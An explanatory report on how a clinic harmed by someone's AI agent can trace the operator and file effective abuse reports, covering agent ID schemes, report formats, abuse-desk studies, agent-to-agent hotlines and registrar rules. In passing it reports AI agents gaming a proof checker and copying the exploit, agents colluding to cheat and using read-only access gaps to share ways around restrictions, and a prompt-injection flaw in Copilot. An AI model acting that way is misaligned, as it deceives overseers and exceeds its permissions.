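The Agent Name Service, proposed in 2025, borrows from the domain name system. A provider registers an agent under a structured name that includes the provider and the version. A registration authority checks the application, and a certificate lets others verify that the agent is entitled to its name. This is a stronger check than a self-written card gets. But the name is for the published agent, so if the man and a thousand others run the same version, it doesn't distinguish his copy from theirs.

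The agent ID that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 is the only scheme here meant to identify a single instance of an agent. They describe three ways to corrupt it. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, which encrypted connections guard against, or make up an ID and attribute it to a reputable company, which digital signatures guard against. An attacker could also attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Preventing this requires a way to tie the ID to each thing the agent sends, which existing standards for marking the origin of images and text might provide.

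Their IDs could also link an agent to the agents it starts. In one of their scenarios, a scammer's agent uses different companies' models to create several other agents that make phone calls. The telephone company records each caller's ID, and investigators follow the links back to the first agent and its user. The scheme fails if the scammer uses an AI company that doesn't issue IDs, unless the telephone company refuses to connect agents without them.

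| Scheme | Contact for complaints | Who checks the information | What it identifies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed request and key file | None | The site checks the signature; nobody checks who runs the agent | The web address that published the key, often a company's |
| Signature Agent Card | Optional, general | Nobody; the provider writes it | A bot or a platform |
| A2A agent card | None specific to abuse; optional company name and web address | Nobody has to; the publisher may sign the card | An agent service, perhaps with its company |
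| Agent Name Service | None in the name itself | A registration authority | A provider's agent and its version |
| Agent ID | Could include or link to the company running the agent | That company would sign it | One instance |

### Reporting forms for people who are not customers

If the directories fail, the clinic can write directly to a company that might be serving the model. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Nine of the business platforms let customers choose between providers, so the clinic may know the product without knowing which company served the model. Writing to all three companies would still cover most of the possibilities, if each has somewhere to send a report.

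In July 2026, OpenAI's help page on reporting content offered a public web form and buttons inside its products. It covered conversations, shared links, customised versions of ChatGPT, advertisements, websites made with ChatGPT and posts on the company's forums. All of these are on OpenAI's own services, and the person complaining can open or link to them. The page listed no way to report what an agent did on somebody else's website.

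The clinic could still use the form and explain the problem in its own words. It is hard to tell whether the message would reach anyone who could find the man's account. According to the page, reported domains may go to a team that keeps ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources, which would not help the clinic keep an unwanted agent off its site. The page also gave no time frame for a reply.

Many companies also have a public channel for security researchers. Eighteen of the 30 agents in the Index had a reward scheme for finding bugs or a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. The staff who read those reports can probably recognise an urgent technical problem. But an agent that keeps reloading a form because its user forgot to set a limit may have no bug, and the staff could reasonably close the case.

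The Index records the legal name of the company behind each agent and where it is incorporated, which a victim's lawyer needs for a formal letter, but none of its 45 fields is for an abuse contact. Staufer and colleagues asked all the companies to check their entries and gave them four weeks. Only 23% had responded at all by publication, and companies sent substantive comments on just four of the 30 agents. Companies may respond better to the clinic, since a report of harm is more urgent than a request to proofread an entry, but these figures give little reason to rely on a general address.

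### Keeping the operator's name private

A large company's agent can carry its operator's name and email address with little downside. The same requirement would make the man in the example identify himself to every website his agent visits, and he may be using it to look for a doctor, a lawyer or a new job. Meunier and Major warn that a signing key tied to one person exposes personal information and lets sites track that person. They recommend keys that represent a company or a role.

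Leaving out the user's name isn't enough to protect him. Chan and colleagues point out that the times and details of an agent's activity, which an incident report might include, can reveal who its user is. An ID that stays the same for months would let websites combine their records and build a profile, much as advertisers do with cookies. Advertisers or political campaigns could then try to influence the agent, and through it the user.

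Another risk is punishing the wrong person, or punishing the right one far too harshly. Shambaugh withheld his clues about the Rathbun operator for that reason, but if the operator's name had been public, strangers could have acted without his restraint.

The usual reply is that the clinic only needs its message to reach the man and doesn't need to know who he is. An intermediary that knows both the agent's identifier and the customer's address can forward a complaint without revealing the customer's name. Domain registrars already do this. Under rules ICANN introduced in 2018, a registrar that hides a domain holder's email address has to offer a web form or a forwarding address that reaches the holder without identifying them. A host or a model provider could do the same with the customer details it already has.

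Chan and colleagues suggest a related arrangement in which an agent's ID contains its user's identity, but only government authorities can read that identity. They admit that it is hard to stop someone who has the identity from passing it on. Forwarding carries a similar risk because the intermediary's records connect agents to people, and a thief could steal those records or an overreaching government could demand them. Hosts already face this risk, since they need to know whom to bill.

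I find the case for forwarding the complaint convincing when the operator is careless. The man would be embarrassed, stop the agent and perhaps apologise, and nobody would have to publish his name. The case is much weaker when the operator means to cause harm. He can ignore the message or take it as a warning to move to another host, and unless the intermediary removes the clinic's details, he also learns who complained. The clinic can't tell whether he has read the message. The intermediary then has to be willing to switch off the agent without him, and when someone runs an open-weight model on his own computer, there may be no intermediary to ask.

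## Writing a report that the receiver can act on

Once the clinic has found the host's abuse mailbox, it has to write a report that lets the staff there work out which customer is responsible, check that something is wrong and decide what to do. Free-text complaints make this slow because someone has to read each one to look for the IP address, which may be in the first line, only in a screenshot or missing.

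Email companies ran into the problem of incompatible report formats early because they exchange complaints in bulk. Several designed their own formats, and the companies receiving the reports had to write software for each one. In 2010 an internet standard, RFC 5965, gave them a common format, the Abuse Reporting Format (ARF). When someone clicks "report spam", their mail provider can send an ARF report to the company the email came from. Software there can match the report to a customer and count the complaints about that customer before staff look at it.

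### What ARF and XARF reports contain

Suppose the man's agent has also sent the clinic 38 emails asking about cancellations, and the receptionist marks them as spam. Her mail provider's report has three parts: a short explanation for a human reader, a block of labelled fields for software, and a copy of an offending email or its headers. The middle part might look like this:

```
Feedback-Type: abuse
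User-Agent: ExampleMailReporter/2.1
Version: 1
Original-Mail-From: <bookings@earlyslot.example>
Original-Rcpt-To: <desk@clinic.example>
Arrival-Date: Mon, 12 Oct 2026 08:14:07 +0100
Source-IP: 192.0.2.44
Reported-Domain: earlyslot.example
Incidents: 38
```

The first three fields are required. `Feedback-Type` is the kind of complaint, and other values include "fraud" and "virus". `User-Agent` is the software that wrote the report, not the AI agent. `Version` is the version of the report format.

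The other fields are optional. `Original-Mail-From` and `Original-Rcpt-To` are the sender's and recipient's addresses. `Arrival-Date` ends with the time zone, here one hour ahead of UTC. `Source-IP` is the IP address of the server that delivered the email, and `Reported-Domain` is the domain the reporter thinks is responsible. `Incidents` is the number of events the report covers, and a receiver assumes one if the field is missing.

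ARF needs an email as evidence, so it can't describe the flood of requests to the booking form. The Extended Abuse Reporting Format (XARF) covers other kinds of abuse too, such as attempts to guess passwords and attacks that overload a website. It uses JSON, a text format in which every value has a label. The labels have changed between versions, but in version 3 a report of the flood would look roughly like this:

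```
{
  "Version": "3",
  "ReporterInfo": {
    "ReporterOrg": "Example Physiotherapy",
    "ReporterOrgDomain": "clinic.example",
    "ReporterOrgEmail": "desk@clinic.example"
  },
  "Disclosure": false,
  "Report": {
    "ReportClass": "Activity",
    "ReportType": "DDoS",
    "Date": "2026-10-12T06:52:31Z",
    "SourceIp": "192.0.2.44",
    "DestinationIp": "198.51.100.20",
    "DestinationPort": 443,
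    "Samples": [{
      "ContentType": "text/plain",
      "Base64Encoded": false,
      "Description": "Web server log, first ten requests",
      "Payload": "(log lines go here)"
    }]
  }
}
```

`ReporterInfo` identifies the reporter and gives an address for replies. The reporter can set `Disclosure` to false to ask the host not to pass those details to its customer. `ReportClass` and `ReportType` categorize the complaint. "DDoS" normally means a deliberate flood from many machines, which doesn't quite fit one careless man's server, but it should get the report to the right staff.

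`SourceIp` is the address the flood comes from, and the two `Destination` fields are the clinic's address and the port that secure websites use. `Samples` holds the evidence, with a description and a note on how the reporter encoded it. The "Z" at the end of `Date` means the time is in UTC, an hour behind the clinic's clock, which showed 07:52:31.

Neither example has a field for an agent ID, the tools the agent used, whether the harm is continuing or what the reporter wants done. RFC 5965 allows new fields and complaint types, so the email industry could add them. A clinic that sends one report a year can put the same facts in a clear email instead of writing JSON by hand.

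### What only the operator knows

Much of the advice on reporting agent incidents is for investigators looking for the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into three groups. *System factors* come from how a developer built the agent, and *contextual factors* come from its task and surroundings. *Cognitive errors* are failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly. In the clinic's case, the agent program may have no limit on repeated requests, the man never told the agent when to stop, and the agent may be mistaking each slot it releases for a new opening.

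The clinic can't tell which of these explanations is right. Ezell and colleagues would look for the answer in the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Pustozerova and colleagues would add records of what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tasks it handed to other agents and what messages the agents exchanged. Pustozerova and colleagues mainly consider attacks in which the operator is usually the victim and can open its own records.

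| Information | What the clinic can supply | What the operator or its suppliers hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | IP address, email address, any agent ID or signature | Account and session identifiers |
| Time | Log times with the time zone | Time of each model call and tool call |
| Actions | Page requests, slots held, emails received | Instructions, reasoning, memory, any other agents started |
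| Tools | A guess from behaviour, such as a browser and an email account | Names, versions, permissions and errors |
| System | Usually nothing | Model version, settings and the surrounding code |
| Harm | What has gone wrong and whether it is continuing | Perhaps nothing |

Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports give the exact model and system version, but they accept that outsiders lack some of this information and suggest that developers add it later. If an abuse desk's form required these details, the clinic couldn't submit its report. A stop request needs only enough detail to find the instance and justify pausing it. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let a malicious email extract a user's confidential data. Microsoft fixed it after outside researchers reported it, although the public advisories don't explain why the agent obeyed the email.

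Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI's users can include a conversation ID when they report a problem, which lets the company find the right logs. The clinic has no such ID, so it has to rely on exact request times. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that clocks on different machines may disagree, so the clinic should send the times of several consecutive requests. Even if its clock is wrong, the gaps between requests may match a pattern in the provider's records.

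The clinic should also report quickly, because those records may not be kept for long. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its rules. Some approved business customers of OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but a private person's booking agent is unlikely to count as high-risk.

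If the harm is a public post or a software package, the victim should save it before asking anyone to remove it. A playbook from AI Investigations, last reviewed in June 2026, recommends keeping an archived copy, a local copy and a screenshot that shows the address and time. It also recommends that witnesses write down what they remember before they discuss it with each other.

### A good report and a poor one

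The clinic might send the host this email:

> Subject: Your server 192.0.2.44 is flooding our booking page now
>
> We are a physiotherapy clinic. A program on your server is stopping patients from booking, and we are asking you to stop it.
>
> Time: It started at 07:52:31 on Monday 12 October 2026 (UTC+1) and was still running at 08:40.
>
> What we see: The program loads our booking form about 12 times a second, roughly 34,500 times in total. It holds appointment slots and releases them a few seconds later. It has also sent us 38 emails from bookings@earlyslot.example. We attach ten log lines from each quarter-hour and one full email with its headers. Our website's address is 198.51.100.20.
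>
> Agent ID: We found none.
>
> Tools: It can fill in web forms and send email. It identifies itself as Chrome, which may be false.
>
> Why we think it is an AI agent: At 08:21 our receptionist answered one of its emails and asked it to stop. Nine seconds later it thanked her by name and asked if Thursday would be easier. We can't rule out a person or a simpler program.
>
> Harm: Three patients have phoned because they can't open the page. We can't block the address ourselves, and our web company opens at 10:00.
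>
> Request: Please contact your customer now. If you can't reach them within 15 minutes, please block traffic from that server to our website. If you can't do that, please pause the server. Please don't delete anything, and keep your logs.
>
> Reply: desk@clinic.example or 01632 960117, until 18:00. You may forward this to your customer without our names and contact details.

The host can use the address and time to find the man's account. It can verify the flood itself by looking for heavy traffic from his server to the clinic's website. It can then phone him and, if he doesn't answer, block that traffic and leave the rest of his server running. The clinic can confirm within minutes whether the block has worked.

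The host can block an AI agent in the same way as an ordinary script, so it hardly matters to the host which one the program is. It matters much more to a model provider, because a program that never calls a model won't appear in the provider's records. The provider could look for calls from the same IP address and for an instruction to reply to the receptionist at 08:21, then pause the account it finds.

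Now suppose that the clinic sends this instead:

> Subject: HACKED!!!
>
> Your AI has been attacking our website all morning and we are losing patients. Shut it down immediately and tell us who is behind it, or you will hear from our lawyer. Screenshot attached.

The host can't identify the customer from this email. A careful staff member would ask for the IP address, the times and some log lines, and the flood would continue until the clinic answered. The email also demands the operator's name, which the host may not be able to give out. A model provider would find it even harder to identify the customer, since it may serve thousands of customers whose agents browse websites.

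A longer complaint isn't necessarily better. By May 2025 the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were banning people whose security reports they judged to be AI-written rubbish, according to a post quoted by Willison (2025). If the clinic adds a page of polished speculation about the agent's motives, a busy recipient may mistake its report for AI-written rubbish too.

### Agents that report other agents

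An agent working alongside a misbehaving one may see far more than the clinic can. The two hotlines that the press reported in September 2026 are meant to collect reports from such agents. According to Multiplayer.it's *Ora gli agenti IA possono segnalarsi tra loro e denunciare comportamenti pericolosi*, an agent that can send data to websites can contact Ryan Greenblatt's AI Contact Hotline with a POST request, the method a browser uses to submit a form. An agent that can only load pages uses a GET request and writes its message into the web address, which the hotline's server records. Agenthotline.ai is for agents with fewer restrictions, which can send a POST request with a single typed command.

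Human victims can't use the first hotline, because Greenblatt offers it to AIs on his profile page and tells everyone else not to use it. Cadena 3 reported that agenthotline.ai takes reports from humans too, but according to Heute's *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline*, the section for humans contains instructions that developers can copy to tell their own agents to report credible signs of unauthorised access, security breaches or misuse of login details.

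Heute counted three reports from agents so far, two of them about an incident at Hugging Face. None of the agents in OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is known to have raised the alarm, so those two reports may have come from other agents or arrived after the attack.

Some AI agents choose whom to email. In September 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier received two emails about security from AI agents that he can't switch off. One agent described itself as a Claude instance with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier calls the emails "vaguely coherent" and supposes that the agents chose him because of their models' training data.

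The best evidence that agents will report each other comes from a Google DeepMind experiment described in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026). The researchers asked 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents to prove 71 mathematical problems. The agents could post on a public board, message each other and read every accepted proof in a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating, and they had a private channel for reporting bugs or grievances.

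The agents had properly solved 37 problems within an hour. Then one found that it could redefine the symbols in a problem to make the statement trivially true, and the automatic checker accepted the result. The system added each accepted proof to the library, so other agents found the trick there and copied it. Twenty-seven minutes later, they had "solved" the other 34 problems. In all, 14 agents cheated, 24 objected in some way and 62 didn't notice.

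Some of the objections would have made good reports. One agent tested the flaw on its own file, declined to use it, warned the others and filed a bug report explaining the method, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026). Others suggested repairs, including at least two that had also cheated. None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody was watching the complaints channel during the run, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library.

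The experiment shows that some agents will report others without being asked, and The Next Web reports that this happened in separate runs. But these agents were competing. The first agent to submit an accepted proof permanently claimed that problem, so honest agents lost problems to the cheats and could gain by complaining. One asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face were helping each other cheat, which may be part of the reason none of them reported it.

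### The objection to agents watching each other

*Les agents d'IA disposent désormais de plateformes sur lesquelles faire des dénonciations*, an article on the French site Developpez, collects objections to the hotlines. Readers compared the hotlines to the Stasi, the East German secret police, and joked about jealous GPT agents denouncing Claude for thinking too independently. The article also warns that a faulty or malicious agent could flood a hotline with false reports, and that misbehaving agents could learn to block other agents from reaching it. Begeek's *Des hotlines pour que les IA puissent dénoncer d'autres IA* (2026) raises a concern about how mutual surveillance would affect cooperation between agents.

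The comparison with the Stasi is stronger as a concern about people than about agents, since a company is entitled to check what its own software does. An agent that mistakes ordinary work for a security breach could send a user's emails or passwords to a stranger. Pustozerova and colleagues' experts were similarly concerned that incident reports in general could leak data and attract attacks on the systems that collect them.

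The hotline for restricted agents also relies on a gap that agents can misuse, because it has them send messages out through access that their operator meant to be read-only. Clark describes OpenAI agents using the same kind of gap in June to write 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where they shared answers and ways around their restrictions. An operator who closes the gap to prevent this also cuts its agents off from the hotline. Training agents to report through the gap might also make them better at misusing it.

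DeepMind's researchers prefer reporting channels that the operator provides and can inspect. An agent could then report a problem without sending private data to an outsider, and the operator could switch off whatever it reported. These channels need someone on duty to read the reports, which the experiment lacked. They also wouldn't help the clinic if the man is the operator, because he would receive his own agent's reports.

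### Who reads the reports

Neither hotline can require an operator to act, though Greenblatt can investigate a message or pass on a warning. Multiplayer.it advises checking any such report before relying on it, since the agent may be wrong or someone may have manipulated it.

The clinic may not be able to get its case into a public register of incidents either, because on Monday morning it has only its own log. Enkrypt AI, an AI security vendor, lets anyone submit a case to its *Agent Incident Registry*, but it asks for a source it can fetch, such as a news report, a court filing or a researcher's write-up, and sets aside anything it can't verify.

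Calling OpenAI wouldn't get the clinic much further. OpenAI has a phone line that people can use without an account, but an AI answers it. According to the company's help page, the AI can't submit a report, escalate a case, connect the caller to a person or guarantee a follow-up. At most, it can direct the caller to another channel, where the clinic would have to start again.

Companies may soon have firmer duties to each other. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the Shared AI Findings Exchange, a proposal from a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Companies that joined would have to disclose certain agent incidents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. Those records could later help the clinic show what happened, but the duty to disclose wouldn't require a company to answer the clinic's email while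 the agent is still running.

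## What email and hosting abuse desks achieve with reports

The clinic's email has reached the host's *abuse desk*, the staff and software that receive complaints, check them and act on them. *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* (Jhaveri, Çetin and colleagues, 2017) surveyed how companies handle such complaints and found that most cleanup depends on voluntary action. Someone reports the abuse, an intermediary such as a host decides whether to pass the report on, and the owner of the machine or website decides whether to fix it. The host has a reason to hesitate, because helping the clinic would mean restraining a paying customer.

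### From the inbox to a suspended server

M3AAWG, an industry group that works against online abuse, advises hosts to use software that opens a numbered ticket for each complaint and replies automatically with the number and a copy of the complaint (*Anti-Abuse Best Common Practices for Hosting and Cloud Service Providers*, 2015). The clinic would probably get this reply within seconds, but it would show only that the mailbox works. Some automatic replies don't even show which complaint they answer. The Threat Report lists real subject lines such as "Action Required" and "Thanks for your report. Here are some extra resources."

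Some hosts prefer a form. AWS, Amazon's cloud-hosting business, asks anyone reporting hostile traffic for logs that show the time and both sides' IP addresses and ports. The clinic's email includes everything except the ports, so AWS might have to ask for them before it could start investigating.

Staff then look for other tickets about the same server, so they don't investigate one problem many times. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) studied nine years of a Dutch host's internal records and found one notice to a customer that covered 1,575 automated spam complaints from a single day. Another automated system sent the host the same complaint about an attack every 15 seconds.

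The desk also has to choose which reports to read first. *Abuse Desk Common Practices* (2007), which the same group published under its earlier name, MAAWG, says desks rarely had enough staff for the thousands of complaints they received each day. The 2015 guide has five priority levels, with child abuse material on the highest, attacks that overload a website on the second and spam on the fourth. The clinic's flood belongs on the second level, but the guide also tells staff to consider the scale of a problem, and 12 page loads a second is small for an attack.

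A host can usually identify the customer a complaint is about easily. Bijmans and colleagues found one of the Dutch host's IP addresses in 87% of the complaints, and the host's records linked 99.7% of those to a customer.

Next, M3AAWG wants staff to confirm that the complaint is valid, tell the customer which terms he may have broken and give him time to fix the problem. If he doesn't respond, the host should be able to suspend his service or switch off part of it, such as outgoing email. If the abuse continues, the host should end the contract. Staff should handle fraudulent accounts differently and take care not to alert the people behind them.

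The guide doesn't specify how long a customer should get. StopBadware, a non-profit that fights malware, suggested that hosts acknowledge a complaint within one business day and evaluate it within two, according to SC Media. This would have been a big improvement, since some hosts were waiting weeks to pass complaints on, but it would still be too slow to help the clinic on Monday morning.

The clinic may not learn much about the outcome. M3AAWG considers an acknowledgement a sufficient reply to most complaints. AWS tells the reporter when it has finished an investigation but doesn't share the details. It may share the reporter's information if the investigation requires it, so asking for anonymity, as the clinic did, might not guarantee it.

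### Complaints that go back to the customer

Some companies first send the complaint to the customer it is about. Cloudflare runs a network between websites and their visitors, and another company often hosts the website itself. According to Cloudflare's *Customer abuse report obligations*, its staff send complaints to the domain's owner or the abuse contact on the account. If the customer doesn't provide or monitor a contact, the complaint goes to the host. A customer who doesn't answer within 24 hours risks losing the service. If the man had put his domain behind Cloudflare, he would receive the clinic's complaint himself and could leave it unread until Tuesday morning without missing the deadline.

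Forwarding a report to a host works only if the host reads it. Bijmans and colleagues found that Cloudflare had forwarded more than 30,000 copyright complaints to the Dutch host. The host had two folders named "Ignore - Cloudflare", and the larger one contained 12,830 emails. It acted on forwarded complaints when it feared the original complainant. It took complaints from BREIN, a Dutch anti-piracy group, seriously because it couldn't "afford problems with these people".

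Complaints can also stall with a reseller. One of the Dutch host's resellers said that it couldn't control every client and hadn't noticed the recent complaints.

From 2015 the Dutch host also asked customers who streamed copyrighted material to put a complaint tool on their websites. Copyright complaints to the host then fell sharply, because complainants were writing directly to the customers. A host's complaint count can therefore fall even when abuse does not.

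### Experiments with hacked websites

A detailed complaint speeds up cleanup. Vasek and Moore tested this in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (2012), using websites that the public had reported to StopBadware over two months in 2011 for spreading malware. One day after the researchers sent detailed notices about some of the websites, 32% of those were clean, compared with 13% of the websites for which they sent none. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%. The gap was slightly smaller after 16 days than after one, so the notices seem to have had most of their effect on the first day.

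Notices with only a minimal description worked about as well as no notice, possibly because staff can check a detailed notice quickly but have to investigate a vague one. A second notice from another source didn't help either. 45% of the websites became clean without a notice, so a complainant who sees a problem disappear can't be sure that the complaint was the reason.

Industry guides tell desks to consider who is complaining. Çetin, Jhaveri and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, tested whether the sender affects cleanup. They used a private list of websites infected by Asprox, a network of hijacked machines, so nobody else had sent notices based on the same list. They randomly assigned 486 websites to no notice or to a notice from one of three senders: an unknown individual with a Gmail address, Delft University of Technology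 or StopBadware. Each notice went to both the host and the website's owner. The notices were identical apart from the sender and a link to a page of cleanup advice.

| Sender of the notice | Clean after 16 days, first campaign (December 2014) | Clean after 16 days, second campaign (from January 2015) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No notice | 35% of 17 websites | 26% of 229 |
| Individual | 70% of 23 | 49% of 57 |
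| University | 65% of 17 | 44% of 61 |
| StopBadware | 81% of 20 | 48% of 62 |

Notices clearly helped in both campaigns, but the differences between senders were not statistically significant. The first campaign was too small to rule out an advantage for StopBadware. The second had about 60 websites per sender, and the unknown individual did as well as StopBadware, which is encouraging for a clinic that no abuse desk has heard of.

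Cleanup rates fell in the second campaign because the attackers had changed their methods and the infection was harder to find. Even a good report is less effective when the recipient can't confirm the problem. The advice pages made little difference because few people opened them. Where Çetin and colleagues could track visits, only about 9% of hosts and 7% of website owners visited the pages. The clinic should therefore put its evidence in the email rather than behind a link.

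The results also depend on whether the message reaches someone who can fix the problem. Google's *Helping webmasters re-secure their sites* reports that 75% of website owners re-secured their sites when the company worked directly with them, in a median of three days. These owners had a strong incentive, because Google was warning visitors about their sites. *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016) examined owners' requests to have the warnings removed and found that 80% had cleaned their sites by their first request. The rest spent a median of one week removing the attackers' code.

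Mass emails about weaknesses that attackers might exploit later have had weaker results. In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues notified thousands of network owners about insecure systems. Direct emails with the details in the message worked best, but most recipients did nothing, and reminders didn't help. In *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable websites, but only 5.8% reached their recipients. When an owner did read a report, the chance of a fix was about 40%, so the main problem was getting reports to owners.

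### Cutting off the connection first

Besides sending an email, a broadband company can put a customer in a *walled garden*, a restricted connection that blocks most of the internet and shows a page explaining what is wrong. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues tested this in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), a study that included a randomised trial with 220 customers of a medium-sized provider. The customers had cameras or other devices infected with Mirai, a program that uses infected devices to attack websites.

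Within 14 days, 92% of the infections in the quarantined group were gone. Email alone had no measurable effect compared with doing nothing. Even when customers received no notice, 58% to 74% of infections disappeared, perhaps partly because restarting a device removes Mirai. Quarantine therefore accounts for only part of the 92%. It still worked much better than email, because customers can overlook an email for weeks but soon notice when their internet stops working.

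### What one host did with 1.3 million complaints

In these experiments, researchers watched from outside and usually couldn't tell whether the host or its customer had ignored a complaint. Bijmans and colleagues could tell for one host, because Dutch investigators had raided it in 2020 and copied its records. It had received about 1.3 million complaints since 2011 and employed fewer than five people who communicated with customers. The host had a reputation for tolerating abuse, and they warn against applying its figures to the whole industry.

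The host notified customers of only 2.6% of the complaints, or just under 10% if copyright complaints are left out. The table compares its record with the priorities in the M3AAWG guide. The times cover only cases in which the host notified a customer.

| Type of complaint | Recommended priority | Complaints that led to a customer notice | Median time to the notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child abuse and other harmful material | Critical | 45.6% | Almost immediate |
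| Attacks that overload a target; servers that control hijacked machines | High | 11.1% | 27.5 hours |
| Malware, phishing and password guessing | Medium | 8.6% | 67.7 hours |
| Spam | Low | 19.0% | 34 hours |
| Port scanning (probing machines for ways in) and comment spam | Very low | 3.9% | 46.6 hours |
| Copyright and trademarks | Varies by country | 0.4% | 123.7 hours |

Spam complaints got more attention than their low priority would suggest because of Spamhaus, whose lists mail providers use to block senders. When the host ignored its complaints, Spamhaus listed larger and larger blocks of the host's addresses, until innocent customers couldn't send email. The host passed on 60% of Spamhaus's spam complaints and 84% of its complaints about servers that controlled hijacked machines. For the latter, it gave customers six hours to fix the problem and automatically suspended those who didn't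 react at once.

The host rarely did this for complaints from individuals, and it almost never acted on those from Fail2Ban, a program that automatically reports failed logins. But it passed on 72% of phishing complaints from Netcraft, a company that checks its reports thoroughly and monitors the sites afterwards.

This seems to contradict the 2016 experiment, in which an unknown individual's reports did as well as StopBadware's. The results most likely differ because Çetin and colleagues varied the sender's reputation while keeping the evidence the same, and none of their senders could easily punish a host, whereas Spamhaus could. Netcraft's reports also contained better evidence than an automatic complaint, so the host may have responded to the evidence rather than to Netcraft's name. The experiment also covered many ordinary hosts, some of which probably wanted to help, while the Dutch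 host did as little as it could get away with.

If this explanation is right, the clinic's report has a fair chance with a cooperative host and a poor chance with one like the Dutch host. Attacks that overloaded a target were a partial exception, because they could also slow the Dutch host's own network. It monitored outgoing traffic for them and in one case limited a customer's connection speed after a few hours. It is known to have ended customers' contracts only for this kind of abuse, and only four times in nine years. The clinic can't count on a host having the same motive to act, because 12 page loads a second would barely affect the host's network.

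### How far the results apply to AI agents

The biggest difference between a hacked website and an agent is speed. The experiments measured cleanup in days, which is reasonable for a website that may spread malware for weeks. The Dutch host's median time to notify a customer about this type of complaint was 27.5 hours. If the man's host took that long, his agent would load the clinic's form about 1.2 million times before he was notified. An agent that publishes a defamatory post or copies a database can finish before anyone opens the ticket, so a report can only limit further harm.

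Speed is one reason for the clinic to phone as well as write. Staff at the Dutch host once noticed an emailed complaint nine hours late, so they asked the sender to call about urgent cases.

An agent may also be easier to stop than a hacked website is to clean. The website's owner has to find and remove the attacker's code, which took some owners a week. The man running the agent only has to end a program, and his host can block its traffic without understanding it. The experiments may therefore overstate the time needed once someone decides to act, and they give less evidence about how long that decision takes.

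The customer's motive makes a bigger difference. The owner of a hacked website is usually a victim too and gains from fixing it. An agent's operator may not want to stop it, as with MJ Rathbun, and forwarding the complaint then achieves little. The Dutch host had similar customers. It told one reseller that all of the reseller's servers were scanning or attacking other machines and that it would no longer host them, but after some discussion, business continued as usual.

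Complaints about agents can also be harder to confirm. An infected website is often still infected when staff check it, but an agent may have moved on to another clinic by then. Staff would then have only the clinic's log and the host's own traffic records, if the host keeps them. The kind of detail that helped in the 2012 experiment probably matters even more here.

The finding that second notices don't help probably applies less well to reports about an AI agent. In the 2012 experiment, both notices described the same infected website, so the second added little. If forty clinics complained about one agent, each would describe a separate harm, but the host would see the pattern only if its software grouped the complaints by server and staff looked at the total.

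None of these studies involved a model provider, and there is no public evidence of how often model providers act on complaints from outsiders. There is also no obvious equivalent of Spamhaus that could penalize model providers for ignoring those complaints.

Quarantine is probably the most useful idea to borrow. In the broadband trial, it worked at least partly by getting the customer's attention, and the customer still had to fix the device. With an agent, the restriction alone can end the harm. If the host blocks traffic from the man's server to the clinic, patients can book again while he is still at work. He can read the explanation that evening, but the host has to act before hearing his side.

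## What domain registrars must do about abuse reports

Hosts mostly decide for themselves what to do about a complaint, but registrars, the companies that sell domain names to the public, have signed a contract that requires them to investigate it. This contract is the Registrar Accreditation Agreement. ICANN, which coordinates domain names, accredits registrars to sell names under generic endings, such as .com, and makes each of them sign the agreement. ICANN also contracts with a *registry* to run each generic ending and keep the master list of names under it.

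### What section 3.18 requires

ICANN's *2024 Global Amendment to Registrar Accreditation Agreements* (2023) contains the current wording of section 3.18, on abuse. A registrar must publish an email address or web form for abuse reports that is easy to find from its home page. It must confirm receipt of each report, take "reasonable and prompt steps" to investigate, and respond appropriately. It must also keep records of reports and responses, normally for two years, and show them to ICANN on request.

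ICANN's guide to the rules, *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement*, adds that the form can't require a login. The confirmation has to name the registrar, the domain and the date. If the clinic reported the man's domain, the confirmation would prove what it reported and when, which some hosts' automatic replies don't do.

A registrar must monitor a separate email address and telephone number around the clock for police, consumer protection agencies and similar bodies in the countries where it is based or has an office. The clinic can't use these contacts itself. Someone with the power to act must review the authorities' well-founded reports of illegal activity within 24 hours, but the registrar may take longer to act.

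For years the contract required registrars to promptly investigate abuse but not to stop it. CircleID (2014) asked whether "prompt" meant a day, a week or a month, and whether a registrar always had to suspend the domain. Amendments that took effect on 5 April 2024 partly answered the second question by requiring a registrar with "actionable evidence" of *DNS abuse* to promptly stop or disrupt it.

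DNS abuse is a closed list of five things:

- malware;
- botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines;
- phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords or other sensitive information;
- pharming, which secretly redirects people to the wrong website;
- spam, but only if it delivers one of the other four.

The list deliberately leaves out abusive website content. The registrars and registries proposed this exclusion and ICANN agreed, according to ICANN's *2024 Global Amendments to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement*.

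The flood of requests to the clinic's booking form isn't on the list. Neither are the agent's 38 emails about cancellations, since they contain no malware or phishing. The man's registrar would still have to acknowledge the clinic's report and look into it, but it could reasonably tell the clinic to contact the host. That would be good advice, since suspending the domain wouldn't stop the flood.

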